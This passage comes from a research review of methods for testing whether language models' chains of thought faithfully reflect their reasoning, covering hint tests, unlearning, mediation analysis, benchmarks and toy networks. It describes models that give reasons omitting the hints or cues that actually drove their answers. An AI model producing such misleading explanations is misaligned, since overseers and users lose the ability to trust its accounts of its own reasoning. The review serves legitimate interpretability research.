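Tutek and colleagues use the rationale C only to decide what to remove from the weights, so it appears in neither line. If the answer changes after the removal, the original answer depended on something stored in the weights. The test can't show whether writing the step down affected the answer.

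| Method | What the researcher changes | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | The question | The explanation fits a pattern in the model's answers |
| Inserting a mistake | The written reasoning | The answer depends on the text |
| Unlearning | The weights | The answer depends on stored information that the text states |
| Solver | The program | Nothing further, because the output depends on the program by design |

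None of these measures shows the mechanism, the sequence of internal computations that leads from question to answer. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gets closer. In its example, a model answers "Sweden" to a question about the film *Persona* and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed it. The researchers take the model's internal state at chosen words and layers, translate it into concepts or ordinary language, and check whether it supports the explanation. They can require all the translations to agree with the explanation, or at least one.

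Bhan and colleagues accept the criticism that most existing tests measure *self-consistency*, or agreement between different things a model produces, and say it applies to their own method too. Finding Bergman's name in the internal state shows that the model had retrieved it before answering. To show that the name led to "Sweden", someone would have to replace it with another director's and see whether the answer changed.

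### A good prediction and a missed cause

Suppose a model decides loan applications entirely by the applicant's neighbourhood, but its explanations cite income. Richer applicants mostly live in the neighbourhoods it favours. Researchers write 100 follow-up questions, of which 80 change both income and neighbourhood, 10 change only income, and 10 change only neighbourhood. Every change is large enough to reverse the decision if the model uses that detail.

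If an observer believes the explanation, they will predict a new decision whenever income changes. This is right for the 80 questions in which both details change and wrong for the 20 in which only income changes, so the explanation has a precision of 80% although income played no part. Those 20 questions would expose the mistake, but only if someone looked at them separately. Mayne and colleagues drew their follow-up questions from real people's records, which preserve this kind of overlap, and their limit of two changed features would allow income and neighbourhood to change together.

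The unlearning test can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a model has to say whether Paris is farther north than Rome. It recalls that Paris lies at about 49 degrees north and Rome at about 42, writes both figures down, and answers "yes". Researchers then make it unlearn the latitude of Paris. Asked again, the model falls back on the fact that France is mostly north of Italy, and still answers "yes". It had used the latitude, but the test gives the step no credit because a second route led to the same answer:

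answer "yes" if (latitudes show it) or (countries show it)

Removing both facts might change the answer, but the method removes one step at a time, and nobody would know to remove the second fact because it was never in the chain. A program that compares the two latitudes has no other way to reach the answer, so it fails if someone deletes the line with the latitude of Paris.

### Planting a hint

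Researchers can know at least one cause of an answer by adding it to the prompt themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues that biased the models' answers, and found that the models justified the biased answers without mentioning the cues. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that reasoning models also seldom mentioned such cues. These results did much to establish the view that chains of thought are unfaithful.

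Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test before criticizing it. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint towards a randomly chosen different option. One hint was the Stanford professor's opinion described earlier. Another gave the suggested option in metadata, and a third marked it with black squares, which also marked the right answers in a set of worked examples. They counted the chain as unfaithful if the model switched to the suggested option without mentioning the hint. By this standard, at least 80% of the chains from three small models were unfaithful, rising to nearly all with the metadata and black-square hints.

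They object that an explanation that leaves out one influence is incomplete, but the influences it reports may be real. They ran other tests on the chains that had failed. When they replaced the chain with an ellipsis but left the hint in the question, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3B with the black squares. For two larger models the highest figure was 72%. Where the answer changed, the hint alone was not enough to produce the suggested answer, so the model must have needed the text. As described earlier, many of the failed chains also passed the unlearning test. Gemma 3 4B did better on the ellipsis test and worse on unlearning, so the two tests don't always identify the same chains.

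They also sampled 128 chains for each question, to see whether a model that omits the hint once will mention it on another attempt. If n of the samples switch to the suggested answer and m of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − (n − m choose k) / (n choose k)

If two of ten such samples mention the hint, the score is 20% for one attempt and 78% for five. With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference with the other hints.

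This is weaker support than it looks. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its chains for every question, it would reach 89% at 16 attempts, but a user normally sees only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were just luck, the score would have risen for every kind of hint. But even if they were luck, the score would stay almost flat for a hint that the model hardly ever mentions. The experiment shows that Gemma can report the professor's influence, but it provides little evidence about the chains in which Gemma doesn't.

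Their third experiment is the most informative because it separates the two paths from question to answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the chain, which then changes the answer. They measured each effect on the probability of the suggested answer while holding the other path fixed:

direct effect = p(with hint, original chain) − p(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, chain written under the hint) − p(no hint, original chain)

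Suppose the probability of the suggested answer is 0.10 with neither change, 0.35 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.40 when only the chain comes from the hinted version. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The direct path mattered more with the metadata, which states the answer, while the indirect path mattered more with the black squares. For Qwen3-32B, the metadata had a negative indirect effect, meaning the chain made the suggested answer less likely.

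So a chain that fails the hint test may still have helped to cause the answer. But a reader who wants to know why the model chose that answer would never find out about the professor's influence, because the chain transmitted it while giving other reasons. A solver-backed program can have the same flaw. If a hint in the question leads the model to write a different program, the answer will follow from that program, but the program may not reveal the hint.

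The hint test also depends on what counts as a mention of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with their labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors roughly cancel in the overall rate, but they make the judge poor at classifying individual chains, which the follow-up experiments required. The researchers therefore repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

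### Training towards one measure

If all the measures captured the same property, a model trained to do better on one should improve on the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this with a method called FaithMATE, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets, one on school science and one on logic. They sampled several chains for each question, scored them with one measure, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They then scored the trained model on all six measures.

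One measure uses unlearning. Four others alter the chain by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or rewording it. The sixth compares the words in the question that most influenced the answer with those that most influenced the chain. Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how researchers identify a mention of the hint.

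Contextual and parametric faithfulness tended to rise together. Training towards one of the four contextual measures, which alter the text, also raised the unlearning score, the parametric measure, in 40 of 48 combinations of model, measure, dataset and training method. Training towards the unlearning score raised the contextual measures in 47 of 55. Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable target. The size of the gains supports this better than the success rates, which are close (83% and 85%), and the second rate leaves out one combination of model and training method on the logic questions. On the two contextual measures that improved most consistently, training towards the unlearning score achieved 83% to 86% of the gain from training on those measures directly. Training towards a contextual measure achieved about 21% to 83% of the gain in the unlearning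 score from direct training, depending on the measure.

The text-altering measures agreed less well. Training towards one measure raised the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Training towards the inserted-mistake measure made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the first measure rewards answers that change when the chain contains a mistake, while the second rewards answers that stay the same when only the wording differs.

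So the training may mostly have made answers easier to change. A model whose answers change easily would score higher when researchers cut its chain short, insert mistakes or alter its weights, whether or not its explanations had become more accurate. Another result fits this possibility. When Sun and colleagues combined the weight changes from pairs of trained Llama models, the best combination raised the score for cutting the chain short from 0.12 to 0.38, but all six combinations did worse than the original model on rewording. However, training improved accuracy on the science questions in every case, by 6 to 8 points on average, so it did not simply make the models erratic. Sun and colleagues say they measured agreement between the tests, not whether any of them is valid.

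### Comparing the measures with human labels

Agreement between tests would matter less if researchers could check each test against the truth. Shen and colleagues built FaithCoT-Bench, their collection of expert-labelled chains, partly to allow this. The experts discussed the cases they disagreed on and discarded any they couldn't resolve, which partly explains their high final agreement. The most common signs of unfaithfulness they recorded were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%).

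The benchmark compares eleven methods for detecting unfaithful chains, and language models acting as judges generally did best. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to logic questions, the best judge had an F1 score of 77.7 (F1 combines what share of the unfaithful chains a method finds with how often its flags are correct). Inserting mistakes scored 47.9 and random guessing 35.4. The judges' success is unsurprising because they read the same text as the experts and look for similar signs.

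*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examines whether the measures detect unfaithfulness or just wrong answers. It reanalyses the benchmark's chains separately for right and wrong answers. The table covers 633 chains and gives each method's AUC for picking out the unfaithful ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
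|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the answer against the key | 0.70 | – | – |
| Removing steps | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Checking whether earlier text supports each step | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Language model as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Whether the answer was correct predicted the experts' labels better than any of the automatic measures, and only the judge did better. On wrong answers, none of the automatic measures was clearly better than chance. This is a serious gap because wrong answers are where an auditor most needs to tell an honest mistake from a misleading account. In the data that Angdembay and colleagues used, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. The counts that Shen and colleagues published give 52%, so the exact share is uncertain.

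Step removal is worse than chance on correct answers, and the reason matters for the whole dispute. The measure deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability:

score = average over steps of |p(answer | full chain) − p(answer | chain without the step)|

Among correct answers, chains labelled faithful averaged 0.23 and those labelled unfaithful 0.41, although a high score is supposed to indicate a faithful chain. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve the problem recovers easily from a missing step, whereas a model that has built an argument towards an answer it couldn't otherwise reach needs every step. The averages were closer on wrong answers, at 0.37 and 0.40, probably because a model that can't solve the problem has no other way to reach its answer when a step is missing, whether its chain is faithful or not.

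Angdembay and colleagues interpret the disagreement between step removal and the expert labels as a failure of step removal, but the labels could be at fault instead. If a model would have given the same answer without its chain of reasoning, the chain was not necessary, and by Jia and colleagues' standard it was not fully faithful. An expert who sees only the text can't tell whether the chain was necessary. Step removal measures whether the answer depends on the chain, while the experts recorded whether the chain looked like honest reasoning, so the two can disagree even when both are accurate.

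To avoid relying on the experts, Angdembay and colleagues also built their own examples from problems that a model first got wrong, then got right after a hint that its chain didn't mention. Step removal again tended to score these chains as more faithful than the comparison chains, with an AUC of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. But the comparison chains came from problems the model could solve unaided, so low scores for them were to be expected. As Zaman and Srivastava's mediation experiment shows, a chain that omits a hint may also still carry the hint's influence to the answer, in which case a high score is correct.

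### Models whose reasons researchers know

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create explanations whose faithfulness they knew in advance. They edited one copy of a model to give Berlin as the capital of France and another to give London. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

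They tested seven measures, not including unlearning, with two models and four kinds of task. None picked the faithful explanation clearly more than 50% of the time in all eight combinations of model and task. Replacing the chain with filler symbols was right 82% of the time on simple facts with Qwen, but only 28% with Gemma. Rewording the chain was the most reliable measure, scoring above 50% in all eight combinations, though three of those scores were close enough to 50% that they could be due to chance.

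The measure based on prediction scored below 8% everywhere, mostly because of its design. The predictor only had to guess the model's answer to the original question. Both explanations point to "no", so they usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. A follow-up question such as "Is Berlin in France?" could have separated them, and the later prediction tests use questions of this kind. The low score is therefore not evidence against the tests of Chen and colleagues or Mayne and colleagues.

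The known answers were also less certain than the design suggests. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava tried to change the models' beliefs by adding the new facts to the prompt. To check that this had worked, they tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On the analogy task, it did so less than half the time.

Artificial examples may also differ from the cases people care about. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify an answer they had been given, then trained probes that distinguished these chains from ordinary ones in every model. But when they tried the Llama and Qwen probes on the expert-labelled chains, neither reliably detected the unfaithful ones. Probes trained on cases of unmentioned hints carried over better, but only to chains with wrong answers, and this was clear only in Llama.

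The cleanest ground truth comes from models that researchers train from scratch on a task with simple rules. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks on two million sums with one written step. The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

A network could get the final number by subtracting 19 from the 18 it has just written, which Wang and colleagues call *stepwise* reasoning. It could also ignore the written step and calculate everything from the original sum, which they call *skip-step* reasoning. Both methods give 96, so no number of correct examples can show which one the network uses. Changing the 18 to 50 can, because a stepwise network then answers 31 (50 − 19), while a skip-step network still answers 96.

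Wang and colleagues then added random errors to the training data. With few errors in the written step, the networks learned to use it, probably because one operation is easier to learn than two. Above a certain error rate, they used the original sum instead. When 1% of the original sums and 10% of the written steps contained errors, a single network first used the written step and then ignored it later in training.

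Between these stages, the network spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers when the step contradicted the original sum. Changing the 18 to 50 would therefore usually change the answer, but not to 31. Most text-editing tests and the unlearning test count any change as a sign of faithfulness, so they would wrongly indicate that the network had followed the step. Somov and colleagues' stricter measure would avoid this error because it requires the particular answer that the edit implies.

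Experiments like this can show whether a test works when there are only two possible routes and researchers know both. Wang and colleagues used them to study how unfaithful reasoning develops, and did not try the prediction or unlearning tests on their networks. They caution against applying the results to language models without much more evidence, and did not study reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train reasoning models. Although the researchers knew the rules behind the data, they had to intervene to find out which route even these small networks had learned. Nobody has a list of the possible routes for a language model that predicts a resignation or interprets a contract, so a test that reliably separates two known routes could still miss the one the model used.
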